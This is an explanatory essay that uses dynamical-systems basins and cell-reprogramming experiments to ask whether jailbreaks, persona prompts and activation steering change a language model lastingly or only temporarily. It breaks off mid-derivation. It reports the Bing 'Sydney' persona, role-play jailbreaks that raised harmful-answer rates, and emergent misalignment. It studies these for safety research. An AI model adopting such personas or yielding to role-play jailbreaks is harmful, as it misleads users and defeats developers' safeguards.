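# Do behavioural interventions move a language model into a new basin or only push it temporarily?

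## What would it mean for a language model to be in a basin?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a model like this continuing a written conversation. Developers train these models towards a fairly steady character, the helpful assistant. Users can still move a model away from that character within one conversation, and researchers have methods for moving it back. In either case, the new behaviour may last on its own, or it may last only while something keeps pushing the model towards it. The vocabulary for this distinction comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which a basin is the set of starting points from which a system settles into one particular pattern. Biologists use the same idea to describe cells that change type.

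In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just built into its search engine, Bing. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) prints the whole exchange. About an hour in, after questions about its "shadow self" and its secrets, the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose tried to change the subject to movies, and it wrote about romantic movies it would like to watch with him. When he asked which programming languages it knew, it listed Python, C++ and Java, then added the language of love. He then asked it to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake, and it gave him several sober paragraphs of advice on rakes. He thanked it, calling it Sydney, and it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He replied that he didn't, but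 had the feeling that it did, and it started writing about love again.

The transcript fits at least three accounts of whether the Sydney persona persisted. Sydney may have been present throughout, even while the model was giving advice about rakes. The request for search mode may have brought the assistant persona back only for as long as the shopping lasted. Or the assistant may have fully returned, until Roose's last two remarks, which named Sydney and invited more, brought Sydney back. One conversation can't distinguish between these accounts, partly because every line of the earlier courtship was still in the model's context each time it wrote a reply.

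### What the next reply depends on

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them, and they usually stay fixed during a conversation. The model reads text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, it computes activations, lists of numbers that successive layers of the network update, and then a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs from an identical start can produce different text.

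At every turn the model works from the transcript, the text of the conversation so far. To avoid repeating computation, the software keeps a KV cache, which stores a "key" and a "value" for each token at each attention layer, where later tokens draw on earlier ones. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the same model can rebuild this cache almost exactly by rereading the transcript, which matters for how a persona carries over from one turn to the next.

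The state of the model, then, is everything that fixes the odds of the next reply: the weights, the contents of the context, and any intervention active at that moment. *Chaos in reason* (2026) has a compact notation for this. If H(t) stands for the activations across the context window at step t, one pass through the network gives H(t+1) = F(H(t)), with F fixed by the weights. A system whose next state follows from its present one by a fixed rule is a discrete-time dynamical system, so talk of attractors is at least well formed here. (With random sampling, the rule gives odds for the next state instead of a single one.)

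A persona is a stable, recognisable profile of behaviour that the model adopts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to continue the speech of many characters, real and fictional, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin define the term more narrowly. For them, a persona has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that can reappear in other conversations, whereas a model playing Charles Darwin may only be playing a shallow role while keeping the assistant's profile underneath.

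Prompts and jailbreaks both change the state by adding text to it. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models of modest size (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and an instruction to play somebody likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they were given the questions alone.

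In activation steering, the experimenter picks a direction in the model's activations and adds a vector along it while the model writes, without editing the text. Lu and colleagues chose the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. Steering towards the assistant end made the same jailbreaks noticeably less effective.

Removing an intervention therefore means different things depending on its type. An experimenter can switch off a steering vector between one token and the next, but the text the model wrote under its influence stays in the transcript. A jailbreak prompt also stays in the transcript unless someone deletes it.

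### The double well

The simplest system with two places to settle has a single variable, x, and this rule for how x changes over time:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Here u is an outside push, set to zero for now. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, uses the equation without the push to introduce bistability, the existence of two stable states. Movement stops where the right-hand side is zero, at −1, 0 and +1. The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², determines whether a small displacement from each of these points grows or shrinks. At −1 and +1 the slope is −2, so a small displacement shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every half unit of time. At 0 the slope is +1, so it grows.

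So −1 and +1 are attractors, meaning that the system settles there and returns after small disturbances. The basin of −1 is every negative value of x, the basin of +1 is every positive value, and 0 is the boundary. The system moves like a ball rolling without momentum over a landscape whose height at x is −x²/2 + x⁴/4. The barrier is the hill between the landscape's two valleys, and it rises 0.25 above the valley floors.

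Here −1 represents the default assistant, +1 represents some other persona, and a positive u pushes x to the right. Under a constant push of u = 0.3, the left-hand resting point moves to about −0.79, and x settles there. When the push stops, x returns to −1, however long the push lasted. But during the push, the boundary sits at about −0.34 instead of 0, and the hill between x and the boundary is only about 0.025 high, a tenth of its usual height. A disturbance that would otherwise have been too small can then carry x across.

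Stronger pushes remove the left-hand resting point. Between −1 and 0 the system pulls x leftward, and the pull is strongest at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58), where it equals 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Any push above that figure exceeds the pull throughout this range, so x keeps moving right. At u = 0.5, x moves slowest near −0.58, at a net speed of about 0.115, and takes about 4.97 time units to get from −1 to 0. If the push stops after 4 units, x has reached only about −0.32, which is still left of the boundary, so it returns to −1. If the push stops after 6 units, x has reached about +0.77, so it continues to +1 and stays there.

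Strength and duration trade off against each other. At u = 1 the crossing takes about 1.4 units. Climate research has a practical interest in this trade, because warming may pass the threshold for melting an ice sheet and then come back below it. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, found that for slow changes that only just exceed the threshold, the line between returning and tipping lies where the peak excess times the square of its duration equals a constant. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, extended the result to larger excesses. For a push that switches on and off abruptly, their critical duration is

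T = (2/√H) · arctan(1/√H)

where H is the excess over the threshold, divided by the distance below the threshold at which the system normally sits, and T is the duration in scaled units. For large H this comes to roughly 2/H, so the safe time shrinks faster than the older law implied.

Once x has settled at +1 with the push off, moving it back takes a push of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction. This is called hysteresis, which means that the pressure that causes a change differs from the pressure at which the change reverses. Shocklab's *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes* works through a case with the push held at 1 and a variable coefficient, r, in front of x. As r falls from 3, the lower resting point drifts from about −1.5 to about −0.9, then vanishes near r = 2, and x jumps to about 1.6. Raising r back to 3 does not return x to the lower resting point.

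### Four outcomes

The example gives four things that an intervention can do.

| Outcome | In the double well | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Transient displacement | u = 0.5 for 4 units; x gets to −0.32 and falls back to −1 | A user talks the model into a persona and stops, and the persona fades over the following replies |
| Held displacement | u = 0.3 stays on; x sits at −0.79 until the push stops | A standing instruction produces a manner that disappears when the developer removes the instruction |
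| Escape | u = 0.5 for 6 units; x goes on to +1 and remains there | The persona outlasts the pushing and comes back after small interruptions |
| Changed landscape | Someone alters the equation itself; under −x − x³ the only resting point is 0 | Retraining alters the weights, so later conversations have different attractors |

Held displacement is easy to mistake for escape because both look steady while the push lasts. The withdrawal test distinguishes them by removing the push and observing what the model does. Lu and colleagues devised activation capping, a variant of steering that corrects the activations only when they fall below a set level on the Assistant Axis. The cap made the models markedly safer in replayed conversations, but it was applied at every token. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the cap was only holding the models in a displaced state or had moved them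 into a firmer assistant basin, since either would produce good behaviour while the cap was on.

Emergent misalignment is the standard example of a changed landscape. Marks and colleagues describe models that are trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming tasks and then express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. No prompt has to stay in place for this to happen.

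A lasting change counts as an escape only if the new behaviour also recovers from small disturbances after the push has ended. If the landscape had no valleys at all, so that dx/dt = u, x would stay wherever the push left it, even though there was no second attractor. A conversation could plausibly work like that, with the model keeping up a persona simply because the transcript is full of it. Sydney's return to its earlier behaviour after Roose asked about rakes looks somewhat like such a recovery, but his parting remarks make it unreliable evidence.

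Checking too early can also make a slow return look like an escape. Small displacements from −1 shrink by about 98% within two time units, so an observer who had seen only those might check once, two units after a push. But a push of u = 0.5 lasting 4.9 units, just short of the critical 4.97, leaves x at about −0.03. Two units later x has returned only to about −0.25, and the observer would wrongly report an escape. x takes about 4.5 units from the end of the push to come within 0.05 of its resting point, because it moves slowly near the boundary in either direction. Simulations by Enache and colleagues show how small a difference in duration can change the outcome. At H = 0.2, a push lasting 5.144 scaled units ends in a return, and one lasting 5.14415 ends in a runaway.

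Experiments on language models have the same problem. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, its own output for 30 steps and injected outside text along the way. At high doses, the runs seemed about 14 percentage points less likely to stay where the injection had put them. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, this drop shrank to about 4 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

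### A state that grows and a push that never stops

Conversations differ from this picture in two ways. First, a conversation can't return to an earlier state the way x can return to −1, because every turn adds text to the state. *Chaos in reason* keeps the state a constant size by assuming a fixed window that drops its oldest entry at each step, but a chat usually keeps its whole transcript until it reaches the model's limit (128,000 tokens for gpt-4o-mini).

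Earlier pushes stay in that growing text, which the model rereads at every turn. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and dataset. A user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer, and the dialogue then closed with an instruction to answer factually. After this reset, a "hysteresis gap" of 0.303 remained. The length of the dialogue was not responsible, because histories of equal length with neutral reminders in place of the pressure left a gap of −0.007. Insistence alone was not responsible either, because when the user pressed for the correct answer, the models afterwards gave it a probability of 0.755 and the wrong one 0.053. The 0.303 gap does not establish that the models had left their original basin, because the wrong arguments were still in the transcript, and a displacement sustained by rereading them would leave a gap too.

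The second problem is that u is never zero. We can leave a ball in a valley alone and see where it rolls, but a chat model does nothing until somebody writes to it, and whatever they write pushes it somewhere. Lu and colleagues studied 15,000 user messages from simulated conversations. The content of the latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent message and much less on where the model was before. This is some evidence against deep basins and for held displacement, but it is weaker than it looks, as they partly concede, because a user's latest message itself reflects the conversation up to that point.

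It also makes any apparent recovery harder to interpret. In one of their conversations with Qwen, requests for explanations moved the model towards the assistant, and questions about its invented past moved it away. If a model becomes an assistant again after ten practical questions, it may have returned by itself, or the questions may have moved it back.

The usual way around both problems is to define attractors on something measured from the replies and let the rest of the state vary. The measurement might be the average position on the Assistant Axis, the refusal rate, or the kind of text the model ends up writing. Kaplanski takes the last 4,000 characters of the running text at each step, converts them into a vector that represents their content, and sorts the vectors into groups. A basin is then a set of trajectories that end in the same group, and the barrier is the amount of injected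 text needed to move a run out of it.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "attractor-like basin" to mean a bounded region where a model's conversations with itself keep ending. Every model's region was far from the nearest other model's region, relative to the spread within its own. This shows that models differ from one another, but a model can move to a new basin only if it has at least two. Beckmann and Butlin look for multiple basins within one model's activations. They require a persona's region to be both privileged (the model tends to converge on it) and sticky (the model is hard to move out of it).

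A basin defined this way depends on the choice of measurement. Lu and colleagues found that a model playing an angel and a model playing a demon sit at similar distances from the assistant, so a test that used only the axis would put them in the same place, even though the demon gives harmful answers more often. Sorting text into groups has a different weakness, because random sampling alone can move a run from one group to another. In Kaplanski's main setting, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt finished in different groups about 35% of the time, a rate Kaplanski calls the stochastic floor. If half the runs finish in a different group from their undisturbed twins after an injection, then by this measure the injection has added about 15 percentage points to the rate expected by chance.

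## How do biologists tell a reprogrammed cell from one that has only been pushed?

A skin cell and a nerve cell from the same body carry almost the same DNA. They differ because different genes are active in them, and each keeps its pattern of activity for years. Biologists can change that pattern in a dish with chemicals or added genes. Since 2006, for instance, they have been able to turn skin cells into stem cells by adding a few genes. They then need to find out whether the cells have changed type (an escape, in the terms of the double well) or only look different while the chemicals or added genes are working (a held displacement).

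These experiments draw on an older picture, the "epigenetic landscape", which the biologist Conrad Waddington described in a genetics textbook around 1940. In his best-known drawing of it, published in 1957, a ball representing a cell in an embryo rolls down a slope where valleys keep forking. *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* explains that each fork is an either/or choice between fates, and that the cell's genes determine which branch it takes. Ridges between the valleys then keep the cell from switching to another fate.

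### Cell types as attractors

Waddington's drawing had no equations behind it. The modern version starts from the fact that genes regulate each other: some of them make transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Chang, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *Multistable and multistep dynamics in neutrophil differentiation*, discuss a pair of these, GATA2 and PU.1, which suppress each other. Precursor cells in the blood have a lot of GATA2 and little PU.1, and neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, have the reverse. A toy version of such a circuit needs two equations, with G for the amount of GATA2 and P for the amount of PU.1:

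dP/dt = a/(1 + G²) − P

dG/dt = 3/(1 + P²) − G

Each protein breaks down at a rate proportional to its amount, and the other protein slows its production. The number a is the fastest rate at which the cell can make PU.1. When a is 3, the circuit has two attractors, one with P at 0.38 and G at 2.62 (the precursor) and one with the amounts swapped (the neutrophil). An unstable resting point lies between them, where both amounts are 1.21.

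A human cell's state can be described by the activity levels of its roughly 20,000 genes. The theorist Stuart Kauffman proposed that each stable cell type is an attractor in the space of possible states. *Decomposition of Gene Expression State Space Trajectories* (Mar and Quackenbush, 2009) summarises the reasoning: genes could in principle combine their activity in a practically unlimited number of ways, yet we find only about 250 cell types.

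If Kauffman is right, a cell that has changed type should behave differently from one that has only been pushed temporarily, and experimenters can test for the difference in several ways.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What happens if the cell has entered a new basin |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Removes whatever caused the change and keeps the cells growing | The new type persists through many divisions |
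| Minimum dose and duration | Varies the strength and length of the push before removing it | Cells revert after a weak or short push and stay changed after a longer one |
| Convergence | Uses different agents, or starts from different cell types | The cells arrive at the same state |
| Return after a small disturbance | Nudges a settled cell and waits | The cell goes back to its new type |
| Memory of origin | Compares converted cells that began as different types | Leftover differences fade; if they last, the cells may have settled in different places |
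| Slower recovery near a boundary | Repeats the same small nudge while increasing the push | Each recovery takes longer than the one before |

### Two drugs and one cell type

Huang, Eichler and colleagues (2005), in *Cell fates as high-dimensional attractor states of a complex gene regulatory network*, ran the best-known convergence test. They used HL-60 cells, a human leukaemia line that resembles the precursors of white blood cells. Two different chemicals turn these cells into neutrophils: dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a solvent, and all-trans retinoic acid (ATRA), a derivative of vitamin A. The public data record, *Expression Profiling of HL-60 Cells Stimulated by ATRA and DMSO* (2009), lists the doses as 1.25% DMSO by volume and 10⁻⁷ molar ATRA. The team measured gene activity at the start, five times in the first 18 hours, and then daily until day 7. Gene activity in the two groups of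 cells first diverged and then converged on a common state across 2,773 dimensions. Huang and colleagues called this the first experimental evidence that a cell type is a high-dimensional attractor.

Mar and Quackenbush reanalysed the data and disagreed. They argued that each drug provokes a short-lived reaction to the drug itself and also switches on a programme for making neutrophils that both drugs share. On this account, the paths separate while the short-lived reactions dominate and meet once these fade, so no attractor is needed to explain them. They sorted 2,890 genes by whether one curve could describe a gene's activity under both drugs, and found 1,428 shared "core" genes and 1,462 "transient" ones. The split is rough, because a gene counted as core whenever the data failed to show a clear difference. They also argued that a real attractor should draw cells in after a wide range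 of disturbances, and two drugs are a small sample.

Both readings predict much the same data over the seven days, because the drugs stayed in the dish. Removing the drugs is more informative, and HL-60 neutrophils do badly on this withdrawal test despite passing the convergence test, which complicates the attractor reading. Chang and colleagues, who included two members of the 2005 team, kept cells in 1.25% DMSO for a week, then washed them and put them into lower doses, or none, for another week. They tracked CD11b, a protein on the surface of neutrophils, and found that undifferentiated cells reappeared. This happened even when they first isolated the cells with high CD11b and used only those, so a few resistant cells multiplying in the dish can't explain it.

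The cells show hysteresis. At the same intermediate dose of DMSO, high CD11b was more common among cells coming down from 1.25% than among cells that had started untreated. The whole curve shifted towards lower doses by about 0.2 percentage points. Cells that revert also start dividing again, which inflates their share, so Chang and colleagues think the true gap is larger. However, they followed the forward reaction to day 12 to confirm that it had settled, and if the reverse reaction settles more slowly, some of the measured gap is only delay.

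A cell can show hysteresis and still revert, as the toy circuit shows. The circuit has two attractors only while a is between about 2.70 and 3.54. Suppose that a is normally 2.5 and a drug raises it to 3.6. The precursor attractor disappears and the cell becomes a neutrophil. If the experimenter then reduces the dose until a is 3, the cell remains a neutrophil, although a previously untreated cell given that dose would remain a precursor. If the experimenter removes the drug completely, a falls to 2.5, the neutrophil attractor disappears, and the cell becomes a precursor again. Hysteresis therefore shows that two stable states exist at some dose, but not whether the new state exists without the drug.

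Chang and colleagues also found a displacement that their marker, CD11b, could not detect. They treated cells with 0.8% DMSO for a week, which switched more than half of them to high CD11b, and then isolated the cells that had stayed low. When treated again, these cells converted faster than fresh cells. If they had been resistant, they would have converted more slowly, and if they had missed out only by chance, they would have converted at the same speed. The first treatment had "primed" them, although they looked just like untreated cells in CD11b and in the other early signs the team checked. In medium without DMSO, the priming lasted up to four days and then gradually wore off, as would be expected if the cells were returning to their original state after a small disturbance.

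Averages can also mislead by hiding separate groups of cells. Average CD11b across the whole dish rose smoothly over a week of treatment, but individual cells fell into a low group and a high group. The high group grew as the low one shrank, and the two were about equal on day 3. The halfway point in the average therefore reflected a mixture of converted and unconverted cells.

### Switching the factors off

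In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned mouse fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. According to R&D Systems' *Nuclear Reprogramming*, they began with 24 genes active in embryonic stem cells and forced fibroblasts to express them. Four of these genes, Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc, were enough. Biologists call the resulting cells induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, where "pluripotent" means they can develop into any tissue of the body.

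Viruses carried the four genes into the fibroblasts' DNA, so the push was hard to remove. Later teams therefore put the genes under the control of doxycycline, an antibiotic that keeps them on until the experimenter washes it out of the dish. Two groups used this method in 2008 to find how long the genes had to stay on. Brambrink, Foreman and colleagues, in *Sequential expression of pluripotency markers during direct reprogramming of mouse somatic cells*, found that the minimum was at least 12 days. Stadtfeld, Maherali and colleagues put it at about 10 days, after which the cells sustained the new state themselves. In both studies, a surface marker called SSEA1 appeared well before the cells' own copies of Oct4 came on. Only the activation of Oct4 marked fully converted cells, so the earlier marker was a poor guide to whether the change would last.

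Woltjen, Michael and colleagues (2009) show in *piggyBac transposition reprograms fibroblasts to induced pluripotent stem cells* how the threshold varies between cell lines. They picked 48 colonies that had formed under doxycycline, 39 of which survived as lines, and tested each line in two wells, one with the drug and one without.

| Day | Lines that no longer needed the drug (of 39) |
|---|---|
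| 12 | 3 |
| 15 | 7 |
| 19 | 21 |
| 21 | 31 |
| 23 | 33 |

Lines that had not reached this point quickly flattened and looked like fibroblasts again after the drug was withdrawn. Those that had reached it kept their new character for at least 18 more passages (a passage is a transfer to a fresh dish) and grew as well as their twins on the drug. The 33 out of 39 is a share of colonies that already looked promising when the team picked them, and the share of all the fibroblasts in the dish would be far smaller.

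Woltjen and colleagues found traces of activity from the added genes in some lines after withdrawal, which could have been keeping those cells reprogrammed. To rule this out, they made two lines that each carried a single copy of a package with all four genes, then used an enzyme to cut the package out. In 10 of the 11 descendant lines whose DNA they sequenced, the original sequence at that spot was fully restored, and in the lines they tested after removal, the cells' own pluripotency genes stayed active. I know of no cleaner version of the withdrawal test in this literature, because it removes the added genes instead of only switching them off.

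The same test can expose cells that only look reprogrammed. *Reprogramming of Sheep Fibroblasts into Pluripotency under a Drug-Inducible Expression* describes sheep cells that grew for 20 passages on doxycycline. They had the shape and markers of pluripotent cells, and two of their own pluripotency genes, Sox2 and Nanog, were active. When the researchers withdrew the drug, close to 90% of the colonies lost a standard stem-cell marker. Twenty passages is far longer than the minimum for mouse cells, so long exposure to the drug does not guarantee that cells will stay reprogrammed without it.

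In other cells, the outcome depends on one extra week of exposure to the factors. *Interrupted reprogramming of alveolar type II cells induces progenitor-like cells* reports that colonies of cells from the air sacs of mouse lungs returned to the lung type after two weeks with the factors on and two weeks with them off. When the factors had been on for three weeks or more, cells whose own Oct4 gene was active remained after the factors were withdrawn.

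The strength of a push matters as well as its duration, and in HL-60 cells one can partly replace the other. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Using cell fate attractors to uncover transcriptional regulation of HL60 neutrophil differentiation*, found that the share of cells with CD11b rose with either the dose of ATRA or the days of treatment. To study gene activity, they chose two schedules, 1 micromolar for five days and 0.05 micromolar for seven. But a stronger push isn't always better. Woltjen and colleagues got the most colonies at 1.5 micrograms of doxycycline per millilitre, slightly fewer at 0.15, and drastically fewer at either 0.015 or 15.

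### Waiting for a cell to convert

Most cells that receive the four factors do not convert within a few weeks. Perhaps only a few special cells can convert, or perhaps every cell can, with a small chance in any given week. The two explanations predict similar results early on but different results later. If each line of cells has a constant chance k per week of converting, the unconverted share after t weeks is e^(−kt), which approaches zero. If only a fraction p can ever convert, the unconverted share levels off at 1 − p.

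In *Direct cell reprogramming is a stochastic process amenable to acceleration*, Hanna, Saha and colleagues (2009) used waiting to distinguish reprogrammed cells from cells that had only been pushed. According to *Effects of Collective Histone State Dynamics on Epigenetic Landscape*, they put one founder cell in each well, let it multiply, and counted the wells in which Nanog, a marker of pluripotency, had appeared. The founders were immature B cells (white blood cells) from mice. Within two weeks, only 3% to 5% of the wells contained induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells. When the reprogramming factors were left on for months, almost all of the wells eventually did. Speeding up cell division shortened the wait proportionally, while adding extra Nanog shortened it mostly by means other than faster division.

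This result is strong evidence against the idea that only a small elite of cells can convert. But it applies to families of cells, because a well counts as converted when any descendant of its founder converts. A well that grows from one cell to a million has many chances to convert, and even in successful wells only a small subset of the daughter cells had changed. The result also means that a low conversion rate at two weeks is weak evidence about whether a cell can convert.

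Starting each well with a single founder cell also removes errors caused by selection. If a few cells in a dish were already close to the target type, and these multiply while the others die, the population appears to convert although hardly any cell has. *Neural crest precursors from the skin* concludes that something similar explains a well-known case in which skin cells seem to turn directly into neurons, because most of the neurons came from precursor cells already in the skin.

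The wait also depends on what happened to the cell beforehand. *Lucky iPSCs* describes an experiment in which Di Stefano and colleagues exposed immature mouse B cells to another transcription factor, C/EBPα, for 18 hours before switching on the usual four. Up to 60% of the cells turned on a marker of pluripotency within eight days, and up to 95% did so with two additions to the culture medium. The pulse had no such effect in more mature B cells or in fibroblasts. In the immature B cells, a short push changed how the cells responded to the next one, as it did in the primed HL-60 cells.

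*Single Cell Analysis Reveals the Stochastic Phase of Reprogramming to Pluripotency* (Chung, Kolling and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual model of reprogramming as a long random phase followed by a fast, predictable one. This model fits the landscape reasonably well: a cell wanders on one side of a ridge until it happens to cross, then rolls down the other side.

### Cells that stall, and cells that remember

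Some cells get stuck partway through reprogramming. In *Dissecting direct reprogramming through integrative genomic analysis*, Mikkelsen, Hanna and colleagues (2008) studied stable lines of partially reprogrammed mouse cells. These cells had switched on some stem-cell genes, but they still expressed some transcription factors from their original cell type and still carried chemical tags (methyl groups) on the DNA of important pluripotency genes. Suppressing those transcription factors or treating the cells with a drug that reduces methylation helped them complete reprogramming.

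A cell line that stays half-converted for many generations seems to sit in a third valley, between the original state and the fully reprogrammed one. *A molecular roadmap of reprogramming somatic cells into iPS cells* (2012) reports that reprogramming involves two waves of gene activity and that stalled cells complete the first but never start the second, which suggests where the ridge beyond this valley lies. Raising the level of all four reprogramming factors rescued the stalled cells. An experimenter who knew only that the cells had left the fibroblast state and stopped changing could easily mistake partial reprogramming for full reprogramming.

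Reprogrammed cells may keep traces of the tissue they came from, which biologists call epigenetic memory. *Epigenetic memory in induced pluripotent stem cells* (Kim, Doi and colleagues, 2010) compared mouse iPS cells made from different tissues. Soon after conversion, the cells still had methylation patterns typical of their original tissue, and they turned back into related tissues more readily than into others. Cells made from blood, for example, were better at making blood. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers let the cells differentiate and then reprogrammed them again, or treated them with drugs that alter the packaging of DNA. Polo, Liu and colleagues found in the same year that growing the cells for longer also removed most of the differences.

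Despite this memory, the cells have left the old basin, because they remain pluripotent without the factors. The fading traces suggest that they entered the new basin some way from its lowest point. Memory does affect the convergence test, because two groups of iPS cells compared in their first weeks may look like two different states and turn out, months later, to be the same one.

### When the landscape itself changes

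In Waddington's drawing, the cell moves over a fixed landscape. Ferrell (2012), in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, argued that this picture is wrong for one of the most common events in development, in which a signal from neighbouring cells causes a cell to take on a new fate. In Ferrell's models, the signal removes the valley the cell is in, so the cell moves without having to climb a ridge. The toy circuit behaves this way when *a* rises above 3.54.

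Models of particular cells also treat signals as changing the shape of the landscape. In *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models*, a barrier has to disappear before a cell can move to another attractor. For HL-60 cells, *Noise-Driven Stem Cell and Progenitor Population Dynamics* fits the DMSO data with a neutrophil attractor that appears as the dose goes from 0.5% to 0.7%, and a precursor attractor that vanishes at higher doses. Other landscapes might fit the data in both cases as well. *Novel generic models for differentiating stem cells reveal oscillatory mechanisms* notes that researchers still disagree about which kind of change in the landscape accompanies differentiation, and that experimental support is lacking. The months of waiting in Hanna's wells look more like chance crossings of a barrier that is still there, so cells probably change state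 both ways.

Ferrell's point means that a successful withdrawal test can be read in two ways. The cell may have stayed changed after the signal ended because a ridge separates it from its old valley, or because conditions in the dish have shifted so that the old valley no longer exists. To find out which, biologists can put an untreated cell into the same final conditions. If it keeps the old type while the treated cell keeps the new one, both valleys exist and the difference comes from the cells' histories. Chang and colleagues did this by comparing cells coming down from a high dose with cells that had started with no dose.

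A valley becomes shallow before it disappears, which gives some warning. In the toy circuit with a at 3, a small disturbance to the precursor takes about 2 time units to shrink by half. With a at 3.5, just short of the limit, it takes about 8. Mojtahedi, Skupin and colleagues found related signs in blood precursors becoming red or white cells, in *Cell Fate Decision as High-Dimensional Critical State Transition* (2016). Shortly before committing to a fate, the cells became less alike, while the activity levels of different genes became more closely correlated. Some cells then took the opposite fate to the one the treatment was meant to produce, as we'd expect if the old valley had flattened.

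Researchers now fit landscapes to measurements of single cells. Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Chreode*, trained a model on 2.4 million cells from mouse embryos, sampled at 88 time points. To predict a cell's next state, the model adds three terms to the current one: downhill movement on the landscape, rotation and random spread. The rotation is needed because processes like the cell cycle repeat, which a ball rolling downhill cannot do. Using what the model learned also cut the error of an existing method for predicting the effects of gene edits by 12.4%. But measuring gene activity this way destroys the cell, so the model has to infer movement from snapshots of different cells. This is weaker evidence about stability than watching one colony after the intervention is withdrawn.

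*Sandscapes* (Boukacem, Mani and Francois, 2026) goes further than Ferrell by letting the cells reshape the landscape. In its equations, the more cells a valley holds, the smaller its basin becomes for the rest. This is meant for cases like blood, where the body makes more of whichever cell type has run low. Given only the final cell types, the model reconstructed realistic family trees of blood cells, including known intermediate types. If tissues work like this, a cell's stability depends partly on its neighbours, and a cell that keeps its type in a dish might lose it in the body.

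Raju (2026), in *From Syntax to Semantics*, also proposes scoring stability directly, arguing that researchers check whether a gene edit happened but seldom whether the edited cell has settled. The score measures how consistently cells that received the same edit shifted in the same direction. It averages the cosine of the angle between each cell's shift and the mean shift, so 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean scatter. Across 422 edits and 212,865 cells, the score correlated strongly with the size of the shift (pooled rank correlation 0.833).

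I doubt that this score measures the kind of stability that matters for a withdrawal test. When every cell receives the same push plus some random noise, a bigger push makes the noise relatively smaller, so the cells look better aligned even on flat ground with no valleys. The score also comes from a single snapshot of the cells after the edit, so a population that would drift back once the edit's effect was removed could score as highly as one that would stay.

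## Do model conversations settle into stable states, and how hard are they to dislodge?

Biologists who test whether a treated cell has changed type already know that its original type is stable, but experimenters can't assume this about a language model's usual behaviour. They can make the model respond to its own output, either by putting two copies into conversation or by feeding each text back in as the next input. This is the closest they can come to leaving the model alone. If these runs settle into a pattern, they can disturb the runs and see whether the pattern returns.

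### Debates between copies of one model

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping, uses debates to test whether model conversations settle into stable states. In each debate, one model was told to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, and they exchanged 20 turns. The 20 topics included zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. The debaters were either copies of the same model ("self-play") or different models ("mixed play"), with 17 mixed pairings among seven models. An eighth model, Claude 4.5 Opus, took part only in ten-turn self-play because of its cost.

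Ko and Geiping compared replies using a small network that turns each text into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so that a reply about zoos and one about uniforms could count as close if they were similar in manner. A debate's endpoint is the embedding of its final reply.

The self-play debates started out similar, then diverged by model. A language model judge found differences that a reader would notice. Claude 4.5 Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5), and Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most. Agreement with the previous speaker also rose overall, from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1.

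The debate format could have produced these regions by itself, so Ko and Geiping repeated self-play with both copies as neutral "discussants". The models still separated. Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the runs ended in comparable places. This second check matters more for identifying an attractor, because the runs reached the same region by different random paths. However, the paper presents both results as two-dimensional plots and gives no measure of how closely the repeated runs agreed.

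### How separate are the regions?

Their main number is a basin separation score. For model A, let W(A) be the average squared distance from A's endpoints to their own centre, and let D(A, B) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The score uses whichever other model B is nearest:

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that the nearest other region is farther away than the model's own spread, so they conclude that every model has a distinct basin.

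That reading doesn't survive a little algebra. If g is the distance between the centres of the two sets of endpoints, then D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + g², so

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + g²) / W(A)

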